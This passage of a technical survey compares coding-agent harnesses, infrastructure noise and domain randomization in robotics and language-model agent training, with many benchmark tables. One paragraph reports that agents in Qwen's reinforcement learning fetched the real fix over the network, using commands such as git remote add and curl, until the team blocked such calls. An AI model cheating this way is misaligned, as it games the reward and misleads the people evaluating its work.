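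There is better evidence that the effect of training on an agent's habits depends on the harness. When Du and colleagues applied reinforcement learning in OpenHands, the share of calls that inspected files through the shell fell from 20.1% to 9.7%, while use of the harness's own viewing command rose from 14.5% to 24.6%. In Claude Code, use of the built-in file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. These opposite shifts brought the two agents' overall use of file tools closer together. Malformed calls became rarer in both harnesses.

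*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also found that models trained on OpenHands sessions did poorly in SWE-agent, but transfer from SWE-agent to OpenHands was moderately successful.

Fine-tuning therefore probably contributes to the gap, but the starting models have one too. Qwen3-32B's fall from 29.0% to 8.0% needs another explanation. The model may be bad at working with only a shell.

### The planning explanation

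Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the gap to planning, both explicit and implicit. In explicit planning, the harness asks the model to write a plan before it changes any code, as Claude Code and OpenCode can do. Implicit planning consists of habits within the agent's loop, such as how long it explores and what it tries after a failure. In their view, a fine-tuned model has learned one harness's mix of the two and struggles with another's.

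One experiment tested whether plans matter by giving Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, another open model, plans from several sources in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plans and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the planner could first explore the repository for up to 500 turns. A stronger model's plan may therefore already name the faulty function and the fix, which is part of the work of solving the task. The 15-point gain is good evidence that such help is valuable, but it is only weak evidence about planning conventions.

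They then fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful sessions that GLM-4.7 had produced in Claude Code, each with a planning phase followed by the fix.

| Harness | Before, no plan | Before, own plan | After, no plan | After, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (the training harness) | 42.8% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

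Fine-tuning on only 576 sessions raised every score, including those in two harnesses that the fine-tuning had not used. Scores were slightly higher in a newer version of Claude Code, at 54.6% and 57.2%, but the original model was not tested in that version for comparison.

The reported gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent come from comparing the fine-tuned model with a plan to the original model without one. When the prompt is the same before and after fine-tuning, the gains are 1.6 or 2.0 points in OpenCode and 3.8 or 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent. Earlier research found that scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on this benchmark can spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so the OpenCode gain could be due to chance.

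After fine-tuning, the gap between the best and worst of the three harnesses without a plan grew from 10.6 to 13.6 points. The original model did best in OpenCode, and the fine-tuned model did best in Claude Code, the harness its training sessions came from.

A second version of the model learned only from the planning phases and reached 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as direct evidence of implicit planning. But those phases averaged about 25 turns each, presumably spent mostly on reading and searching with Claude Code's tools, so the model also practiced using the tools. The researchers acknowledge that harnesses differ in tool schemas, parsers and context limits as well as planning, and that their design doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

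Fan and colleagues did separate planning from tools by changing one part of a single harness at a time. In their design, planning means keeping a written plan that the model can update throughout the task. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Full harness | Without planning | With only bash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
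| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Planning clearly helped only the smallest model, and tools helped that model slightly more. Mistral's score fell 23.2 points when it had only bash but did not fall when planning was removed. In about a third of its bash-only attempts, it never edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, where the work suits a shell better, restricting Mistral to bash raised its score from 37.1% to 43.8%. Missing tools therefore explain the low scores in mini-SWE-agent at least as plausibly as missing plans do.

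### Smaller differences in newer models

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports one model's scores in eight harness configurations. The DeepSeek team kept the tasks and sampling settings the same and ran each task eight times on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and three times on Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
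| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (the model writes programs that call the tools) | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The largest gaps between harnesses on the two benchmarks were 8.7 and 6.5 points, or 12% and 7% of the best score. The two harnesses that offer only bash came first and second on both benchmarks, although mini-SWE-agent was the worst harness for five of the six models in the DCAS table. Four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points.

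DeepSeek credits the variety of tools and formats in its training data. That is plausible, but Nex-N1's developers also used varied formats, and DeepSeek did not test a version of its model trained without that variety. The remaining gap is large enough to affect rankings. On DeepSWE, the model narrowly beat the 74.0% that DeepSeek lists for Claude Opus 5 when it used mini-SWE-agent, but with OpenCode it would have fallen behind Kimi K3's 67.5%.

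In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model showed similarly modest differences of 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. For example, OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands often reached its turn limit.

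On a 50-task benchmark, an 8-point difference is four tasks, and an agent can easily solve four more or four fewer on a second try. Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared harness changes with reruns of the same harness in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

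No harness was best for every model, but some pairings worked badly. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely reason is the limit on response length. When Claude Code cut off a response, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended with a cut-off response failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the cut-offs mattered, but the increase could be due to chance.

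Which harness does better can also depend on the tasks. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, and slightly higher on the larger set. DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSWE are 8.7 points higher with mini-SWE-agent.

Size alone doesn't explain why newer models' scores vary less between harnesses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is about as large as the smaller models in the DCAS table, but its scores on the 445 tasks stayed between 66.6% and 71.5% in all three harnesses. Its training probably included more varied tool use than theirs. The comparison is rough, because the harnesses had also changed between the two studies and the second left out the hardest tasks. For Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, removing either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its shell changed the number of tasks solved among the hardest 45 by at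 most one.

A model can score higher in one harness because that harness is better, not only because the model is familiar with it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness, with the agent's context limited to 20,480 tokens. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full history, and 72 when it shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck. The same settings helped three other models without adjustment, so the benefit did not depend on one model's habits. In Fan and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, managing the history added an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window and 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window.

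A model can score higher in another harness than in its own vendor's. In the Qwen team's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.6% in Claude Code and 51.7% in Terminus 2, a harness made for that benchmark.

### Memory and processor limits

An agent's score can change even when the model and harness stay the same. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic changed only the resources available to the containers, and scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and loosest settings (p < 0.01). That is as large as many of the harness differences above.

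gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) lists the six settings, which ran from exactly the resources that each task specified, through 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times that amount, to no limit. ZenML explains that the strictest setting treated the specification as both a guaranteed amount and a hard limit. A program that briefly needed more memory than the task specified could therefore crash, even if its average use was low. At this setting, 5.8% of attempts hit infrastructure errors. According to gu-log, the step up to three times the resources mainly repaired such faults.

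Beyond that point, extra memory can also make new approaches possible. An agent that installs a large library or runs every test in parallel may succeed with 16 GB and fail with 4 GB, while an agent that writes a small script succeeds with either. Training in a container with generous limits can therefore reinforce habits that fail on a smaller machine.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

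Agents can misread a memory limit much as they can misread a sandbox. When Linux stops a program for using too much memory, the shell may print only "Killed", and an agent might look for a bug in the test that was running. The obvious check, `free -h`, can mislead inside a container because it usually shows the whole host's memory. On most current Linux systems, the container's own limit is in `/sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max`.

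## Domain randomization in robotics

Real robots are slow and breakable, so researchers usually train their control software in a simulator, where friction, weights and camera angles never quite match reality. Domain randomization varies these properties during training so that real conditions resemble some that the software was trained on.

### The objective

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ordinary training looks for the policy that earns the most reward in one simulator. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, instead looked for the policy π that maximizes

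E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ | π, μ)} [ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1} ] ].

Here μ is a list of simulator settings, such as the friction of a table, and ρ is the distribution from which the training program draws them. An episode τ is the sequence of states and actions produced when the policy π acts under the settings μ, and p(τ | π, μ) is its probability. The reward at step t is r_t, and T is the number of steps. As in an epistemic POMDP, the policy doesn't see the settings, most of which stay fixed for a whole episode. But engineers choose ρ, so it may not reflect which settings are likely in the real world.

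Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a target on a table that is slippery in half of the episodes and rough in the other half. The rewards are invented.

| Policy | Slippery table | Rough table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hard push | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium push | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Small test nudge, then the right push | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Among the three single pushes, the medium one has the highest average score, although a different push does better on each table. Which push has the highest average depends on ρ. If 80% of the training tables are slippery, the gentle push averages 8 and beats the medium push, so training favors a policy that fails on every rough table. Using the nudge takes one point off the score but gives an average of 9 for any mix of tables.

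### Ignoring a difference or adapting to it

The nudge helps only a policy that remembers how far the puck slid. If only the puck's color varied, the right push would always be the same and the policy could ignore the color.

In an early experiment of this kind, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They describe the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained the network only on simulated images, with unrealistic random colors and patterns on every surface, and varied the lighting, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table. The network could therefore identify the target by its shape but not by its color.

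On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric objects, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3–0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell noticeably when training used fewer than 1,000 textures.

The network learned to ignore only what varied during training. When Tobin and colleagues left the other objects out of the training images, the error on real images of the target alone barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but the error on real images that included other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

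Peng and colleagues studied a task in which the right action changes with the environment. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and they randomized 95 settings, including masses, friction and the delay between actions. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value. One policy had a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier states and actions from step to step.

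| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization alone raised real-world success from 0% to 67%, far more than chance could explain. Adding memory raised it to 89%, but there were so few trials that this further increase could be due to chance. The policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of chips attached under the puck.

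The recurrent policy's real-world success depended heavily on which settings varied in simulation. It fell to 29% with a fixed delay between actions and to 25% without simulated sensor noise, but only to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts. An engineer who thought to vary weight and friction but not delays would have missed one of the settings that mattered most.

### The Rubik's cube hand

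Choosing the ranges by hand takes many rounds of testing on the robot. OpenAI's team automated this step while training a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, called the method automatic domain randomization. For the policy that controls the hand, it works as follows:

1. Training starts in one simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width.
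2. The program picks one setting, fixes it at the upper or lower end of its range, and draws the other settings at random from theirs.
3. It runs the policy and records the number of successes.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inward.

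Between these tests, the policy trains on environments drawn from the current ranges, which widen as it improves.

The team first compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or time ran out.

| Ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand (10 trials) |
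|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training at a larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, so their simulated scores did not predict the difference on the real hand. The manually set ranges were also out of date. A policy from the team's earlier work had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but only 4.0 after the team changed the hardware and simulation. Automatic ranges therefore did better partly because nobody had to retune them.

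For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the robot hand carried them out. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves and completed a full 43-move sequence in 2 of 10 trials. With manually set randomization ranges, the average was 1.8. A separate network estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomization, its orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

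Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy adapted during a trial or had learned one way of moving that worked for every cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, the time per flip fell to roughly 4 seconds, about 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. That is weak evidence of adaptation, because the cube may also have settled into a better position. So they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial and left the cube where it was. The next flip took much longer, and the times then fell again.

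The researchers also found that the policy's memory held some of what it had learned. They trained a small network to judge from this memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The network did little better than chance at the start of a trial but was later right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, which probably matters less for this task, accuracy was only 50–60%.

### Randomization in 2026

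Domain randomization is now standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026). In *HumanX*, for example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot skills such as lifting a box and catching a basketball, each from a single video of a person. They randomized over narrower ranges than Peng and colleagues did, varying the masses of the robot's parts by only 10% either way. They also applied random forces to the robot and the object during training. The policy receives a short history of its own movements, from which it can in principle infer outside forces it has no sensor for.

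HumanX also randomized sensor failures. The cameras that track the object often lose sight of it, especially near the robot's body, so the training program blanks out the object's position at random, more often when the object is close. The rates are tuned to match the real cameras. The real robot picked up the box in 43 of 50 trials and caught and returned the basketball in 41 of 50.

In simulation, success at picking up boxes from new places rose from 50.9% to 94.5% when the team added random forces and random starting positions. For catching and shooting a basketball, success rose from 4.9% to 13.5% in new situations but fell from 93.4% to 86.8% in the original one.

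The most useful properties to vary depend on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Varying the camera position and table height helped most, while varying backgrounds and lighting on their own helped less. Varying everything together gave the best results. Tobin and colleagues had kept the table height fixed because their network had to judge position from a single image.

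### When the gap closes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved conditions under which a policy trained this way does nearly as well as one designed for the real environment. They define the gap as

Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*),

where M* is the real environment, V*(M*) is the expected total reward of the best policy for it, and V^π(M*) is the expected total reward of the trained policy. Suppose training draws with equal probability from M environments and each episode lasts H steps. The gap is then at most of the order of

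D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits how long it takes to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long has twice the total loss but half the loss per step. The policy can use what it sees early on to act better later. This requires memory, and without it the loss can grow in proportion to H in the worst case. If every two environments respond clearly differently to at least one action, the bound grows only with the cube of log H.

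The proof requires strong assumptions. The real environment must be one of the M environments. If there are infinitely many environments, training must have some chance of sampling one that is close to the real environment, and the policy must earn similar rewards in similar environments. Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward, but they don't show that any practical algorithm does this.

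The limit D rules out permanent mistakes. A hand that drops the cube can't pick it up again, and Akkaya and colleagues had the impression that drops were more common early in a trial, before the policy had learned how the cube behaved. If a mistake can't be undone, the policy may learn too late which environment it is in. Chen and colleagues prove that without the limit D, the gap can grow in proportion to H, however long the episode.

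### Limits and replies

Wide randomization ranges can make a policy too cautious. The medium push in the example is a simple case, and *FADA* reports that broad randomization often has this effect on humanoids. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) calls this the tradeoff between robustness and precision. Giving the policy memory reduces the problem, but only if the policy can tell the environments apart in time.

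Wide ranges also make training harder. Akkaya and colleagues found that new policies trained with fixed ranges took longer to learn when the ranges were wider. They suspect that a policy would never succeed if the ranges were wide enough, and so would have nothing to learn from. Widening the ranges gradually avoids this, though their Rubik's cube training still used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

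Other teams also start with easier conditions. *HuMBLE* (2026) added random bumps to the simulated ground because its humanoid stumbled in the real world when a foot landed at an unusual angle. Training starts on flat ground so that the bumps don't spoil the style of the movements. The learning algorithm matters too. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), PPO, a widely used algorithm, struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds, but two other algorithms learned quickly under the same pushes.

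Even very wide ranges can miss the real system if the simulator has no setting for what differs. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges of the settings engineers have listed, but it can't add one they left out. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that many simulators use simplified formulas for motors and friction, and that no choice of numbers in those formulas reproduces the real behavior. They use a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for every episode, to disturb the forces at the robot's joints. They report better results than ordinary randomization in simulation and on a full-sized humanoid.

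Another approach is to measure the real system first. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes uniform randomization for ignoring any data already available from the target system. In Chen and colleagues' general bound, doubling the number of possible environments multiplies the gap by about 2.8, so ruling out implausible ones should help. The offline method fits ρ to recordings from the real system before training, which concentrates ρ on plausible settings while keeping some variation. This suits a laboratory that can measure its own robot, but it helps less when the policy has to run on machines nobody has measured, because the designers still have to guess which differences matter.

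## Training language-model agents on randomized environments

Randomizing a coding agent's machine is harder than randomizing a robotics simulation, where an engineer can change a table's friction by editing one number. Changing the machine can also break the project or its tests. If a project supports only Python 3.11 and training moves it to 3.13, the correct fix may fail the tests, and the reward then discourages that fix. Perhaps for this reason, developers have written more about randomizing the harness, which the tests don't depend on, than about randomizing the machine.

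### What can vary without breaking the task

| What varies | Example | Does the task stay solvable? | Do the tests stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project path | `/srv/code/billing` instead of `/testbed` | Yes | Yes, after a reinstallation, because an editable installation records the old path |
| System image | Debian or Alpine instead of Ubuntu | Usually, though some packages have no ready-made version for Alpine | Only if the reference fix still passes there |
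| Language and package versions | Python 3.12 instead of 3.11 | Only within the range the project supports | Perhaps not, because different tests may fail before the fix |
| Missing tools | No pytest, or no `python` command | Only if the agent can install the tool or work without it | Yes, if grading uses a complete machine |
| Network | Closed, open, or through a proxy | Only if the agent can still get every package it needs | Yes, but an open network may let the agent download the answer |
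| Output format | Shortened results, color codes, extra log lines | Yes, if another command can recover the missing part | Yes |
| Harness | Other tool names, argument names or stopping rules | Yes, if the tools can do the same work | Yes |

Even changing a project's path can make scores wrong without raising an error. If the training program copies the project to a new folder and leaves the original in `/testbed`, Python may keep importing the original. The tests would then run on the original code instead of the agent's edited copy, and a correct fix would score zero.

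Agents have used network access during training to find the fix they were supposed to write. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes removing remotes, branches and tags from the training repositories so that agents couldn't look up the real fix. Later in reinforcement learning, agents reconnected the repository with `git remote add`, or fetched its history with `git clone` or `curl`. The Qwen team left the network open because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, but blocked any tool call that combined a repository link with a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent why. The team then inspected sessions by hand and found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

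When variation in the environment affects the verifier, it corrupts the reward. In KwaiKAT's earlier training, environment variables that the framework set at startup could override system settings, so some verifiers read the wrong values. This gave wrong results on about 6–7% of samples.

### Sampling a machine and checking it

A training program could guard against these problems by testing each sampled machine before the agent uses it:

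```
for each task:
    repeat up to 5 times:
        machine = sample(path, image, versions)
        access  = sample(missing tools, network, output format, harness)
        build(machine)
        check A: the starting code fails the target tests in 2 of 2 runs
        check B: the reference fix passes every test in 4 of 4 runs
        check C: within the limits of access, a known recovery
                 script gets the tests running
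        if A, B and C all hold: stop repeating
    if no machine passed: skip the task
    for attempt = 1 to 8:
        patch = run_agent(task, fresh copy of machine, access)
        reward[attempt] = grade(patch, fresh copy of machine)
    update the model from the 8 rewards
```

The program samples `machine` and `access` separately because only `machine` can affect the tests. Checks A and B use the same six runs as *CodeMidas*. Check C covers missing tools. For example, if `access` removes pytest, the recovery script might install it from a local package server. All eight attempts get the same machine because otherwise one attempt could beat another just because its machine was easier.

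Randomizing paths may still teach the model very little. Suppose the program moves `billing` to `/srv/code/billing`, and five of the eight attempts start with `cd /testbed`. Those five get an error, lose one step and then fix the bug. All eight attempts pass, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose the program also leaves an outdated copy of the project in `/testbed`, and the task asks for a fix in the folder where the harness starts. The same five attempts edit the wrong copy and score 0, while the other three score 1. The successes have an advantage of about +1.29 and the failures about −0.77, so the update favors attempts that stayed in the right folder. To reward checking, the sampler needs some differences that produce no error as well as some that do.

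The sampler discards machines on which nobody could run the tests, such as Mara's laptop without access to `acme-fixtures`. Developers could keep some of these machines and reward an accurate report of the problem instead of a passing test, though they would need a way to grade the report.

Randomizing environments also requires choosing how often each option appears. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analyzed this choice in a toy model where an agent sees which of two situations it is in and picks one of two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 0.6 in the first situation and 0.4 in the second, and action 2 does the reverse. If the first situation has probability ρ, an agent that always picks action 1 earns 0.4 + 0.2ρ on average, while one that picks the better action for each situation earns 0.6.

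With ρ = 0.8, always picking action 1 earns 0.56, only slightly less than the best policy. At the start of training, a general preference for action 1 also grows at a rate proportional to 2ρ − 1. In a simulation with ρ = 0.8, this preference still outweighed the effect of the situation after 800,000 updates. When the researchers added a penalty on large parameters, policies trained with ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 responded to the situation, while those trained with ρ at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 strongly favored one action in both situations.

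A training set with 80% of its projects in `/testbed` could therefore teach the model to default to `/testbed` even when the prompt gives another path. A language model has far more capacity than this four-parameter policy, so the threshold for a coding agent is unlikely to be 70%. The analysis is still a reason to sample paths and shells fairly evenly instead of adding a few unusual machines to a large set of similar ones.

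### Harness variety at KwaiKAT, MiniMax and Qwen

KwaiKAT describes its training of KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding model from mid-2026, as a form of domain randomization. It lists three ways in which a model can overfit to a single harness:

- **Format.** The model learns one way of writing tool calls, and parsing errors rise when the format changes.
- **Context structure.** The model depends on the order in which the harness arranges the history.
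- **Control flow.** The model relies on the harness to decide when to reflect and when to stop, and plans badly without those cues.

KwaiKAT rewrites tool names, arguments, output formats and prompt templates while keeping what the tools do. The same task can then appear in several equivalent harnesses, because the verifier reads test results rather than the harness's records. To train the model to keep diagnosing after the first error, the team also injects faults, including missing or mismatched dependencies, commands that fail temporarily, truncated output and noisy logs.

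During reinforcement learning, the model works in mini-SWE-agent and in more complex harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. A server between the model and the harness records their exchanges, so the training program doesn't depend on each harness's internals. The harnesses differ in whether they keep the full history, summarize it or cut it.

KwaiKAT also trains a second model to judge how the agent worked. Its criteria are based on faults such as running tests without first checking the environment or the test command, so the agent may lose reward directly for an unchecked assumption. Another fault is using bash where a specialized tool exists. Penalizing bash use could itself teach a harness convention, since mini-SWE-agent offers only bash, unless the judge does so only where other tools are available.

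These methods address many of the failures that users report, but KwaiKAT doesn't compare KAT-Coder-V2.5 with a version trained in one harness or without the injected faults. Its main evaluation uses Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so it can't show whether the gains transfer to new harnesses. In that evaluation, the model scored 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its best ranking was on PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw, another training harness.

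MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, reached a similar method after its first attempt failed. Its *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains that the team first expected its M2 model to generalize if it trained with more tools. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when the team switched to another harness. The team then varied the tools, system prompt, user request, environment and tool responses. MiniMax reports that M2 did better than expected in obscure harnesses the team had barely considered, but gives no figures.

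Later accounts extend the same approach. MiniMax's *M2.1* uses the term "scaffold binding" for SWE-bench's practice of testing a model in one harness, which doesn't show how well the model would do in others. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a training system that works with harnesses without access to their internal workings. It also describes containers for projects in several programming languages. Building these containers was less reliable outside Python because of mixed dependencies and version conflicts.

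In outside tests by the Qwen team, M2.1 scored 74.8% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, 71.0% in OpenHands and 70.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a fairly small spread. But its rate of correctly formatted tool calls ranged from 48.0% to 93.8% across five harnesses. Varied training may have helped M2.1 in common harnesses without making it reliable in every format.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* comes closer to a controlled test. The team trained models on different numbers of tool templates, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The templates differed in how the prompt defines the tools, how the model calls them and how results come back, using formats such as JSON, XML, Python-style calls and TypeScript interfaces. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates.

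The rise is good evidence that format variety helps, because the extra templates came without extra data. It is weaker evidence of transfer, since variety could also help a model tested in a format it was trained on.

The finished Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by only 0.7 percentage points across the same three harnesses, but its training sessions came from all three. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 36.2% in one version of Terminus 2 and 25.8% in Qwen Code, although its training included both harnesses. Training in a harness therefore doesn't guarantee a good score in it. As with Nex-N1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the finished model's results can't show how much the variety contributed.

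### A controlled test on tool calls

The clearest experiment on randomization uses single tool calls instead of coding sessions. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected 199 requests that a model can answer by calling the right tool with the right arguments. They then created 22 types of perturbation, each based on a documented failure or an earlier study:

| Part of the interaction | Types | Examples |
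|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | 4 | Typing errors, reworded requests or descriptions |
| The choice of tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name but wrong arguments |
| Information for choosing between tools | 6 | A misleading name or description of a tool's cost or speed |
| What happens after the call | 6 | A timeout, a refused login, a server error, damaged JSON |

Their training method, ToolRL-DR, starts from a 3-billion-parameter model and an existing reinforcement learning recipe. It keeps the recipe's code and settings but replaces about 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones. These cover the first 16 types but none of the runtime errors in the last row.

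In the runtime tests, the harness replaces the result of the model's first call with an error message, and the next response determines the score. The gap for a type of perturbation is

gap = accuracy on clean requests − average accuracy on perturbed requests.

The runtime accuracies below follow from the published clean scores and gaps.

| Version of the 3B model | Clean requests | Runtime errors | Gap in points |
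|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on perturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on half of each | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| Supervised training on clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |

Randomization reduced the gap by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the model encountered no runtime errors during this training. Accuracy on clean requests was essentially unchanged, but the margin of error is about ±6.5 points, so a small loss is possible.

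The original model already had a gap of 23.7 points. Reinforcement learning on clean examples widened the gap and made the model worse at handling runtime errors than it had been before training. Randomization's benefit was mostly in preventing this loss, but it also raised accuracy on runtime errors about four points above the original model's. This supports the idea that training in a clean environment can damage an agent's ability to recover from errors.

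After clean training, the model failed 808 of the 1,194 runtime tests, and in about 380 of those failures it gave up without calling a tool again. After randomized training, it failed 702 tests and gave up in about 240 of them. It gave up in about 140 fewer tests but made about 34 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying.

This benchmark gives full credit for calling the correct tool again, so it rewards persistence even though retrying is the wrong response when a firewall has refused a download on a laptop. It doesn't measure whether the model can tell a temporary fault from a refusal.

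Zhou and colleagues also tested how far training on some perturbations helps with others. With misleading tool information, accuracy was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on the first two groups in the list, and 30.3% after training on a set of the same size that also included misleading information. Training on the first two groups alone therefore gave just over a third of the improvement. For a coding agent, this suggests that varying paths might help somewhat with unfamiliar shells, but less than varying the shells themselves.

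That inference goes well beyond the experiment, which used single tool calls with no project to explore, no dependencies to install and no early mistakes that surface many steps later. The researchers tested the method on only one small model. Across the 21 models they evaluated, larger ones didn't consistently have smaller gaps.

### When varied training lowered accuracy

Training on varied examples doesn't always help. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. Showing web pages at 70% zoom lowered the accuracy of all three by 3 to 8 percentage points. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, on altered pages to try to make it more robust.

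None of the three mixtures of 6,500 altered examples improved accuracy on average. The worst mixture, which combined smaller text with the 70% zoom, lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on simple instructions when the model answered without reasoning first. Increasing the training set to about 25,000 examples lowered accuracy further. On zoomed pages with direct instructions, it fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, even though the training set included zoomed pages.

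The training method may explain the drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues changed only 0.042% of the model's parameters and trained it to reproduce correct answers, without reinforcement learning. Training on a comparison set of 25,000 ordinary examples from existing datasets also lowered accuracy, so fine-tuning may have caused the drop regardless of what the examples contained. However, training on altered pages lowered accuracy mainly on the types of alteration used in training.

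This is a poor test of whether randomization teaches an agent to check its surroundings, because the model receives one image and gives one answer, so it can't run a probe. But it is a useful warning for anyone who plans to fine-tune a coding agent on a few thousand sessions with altered paths and tool names. More variety can lower accuracy on both the original environment and the altered ones, so they should measure both.

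### Collected images

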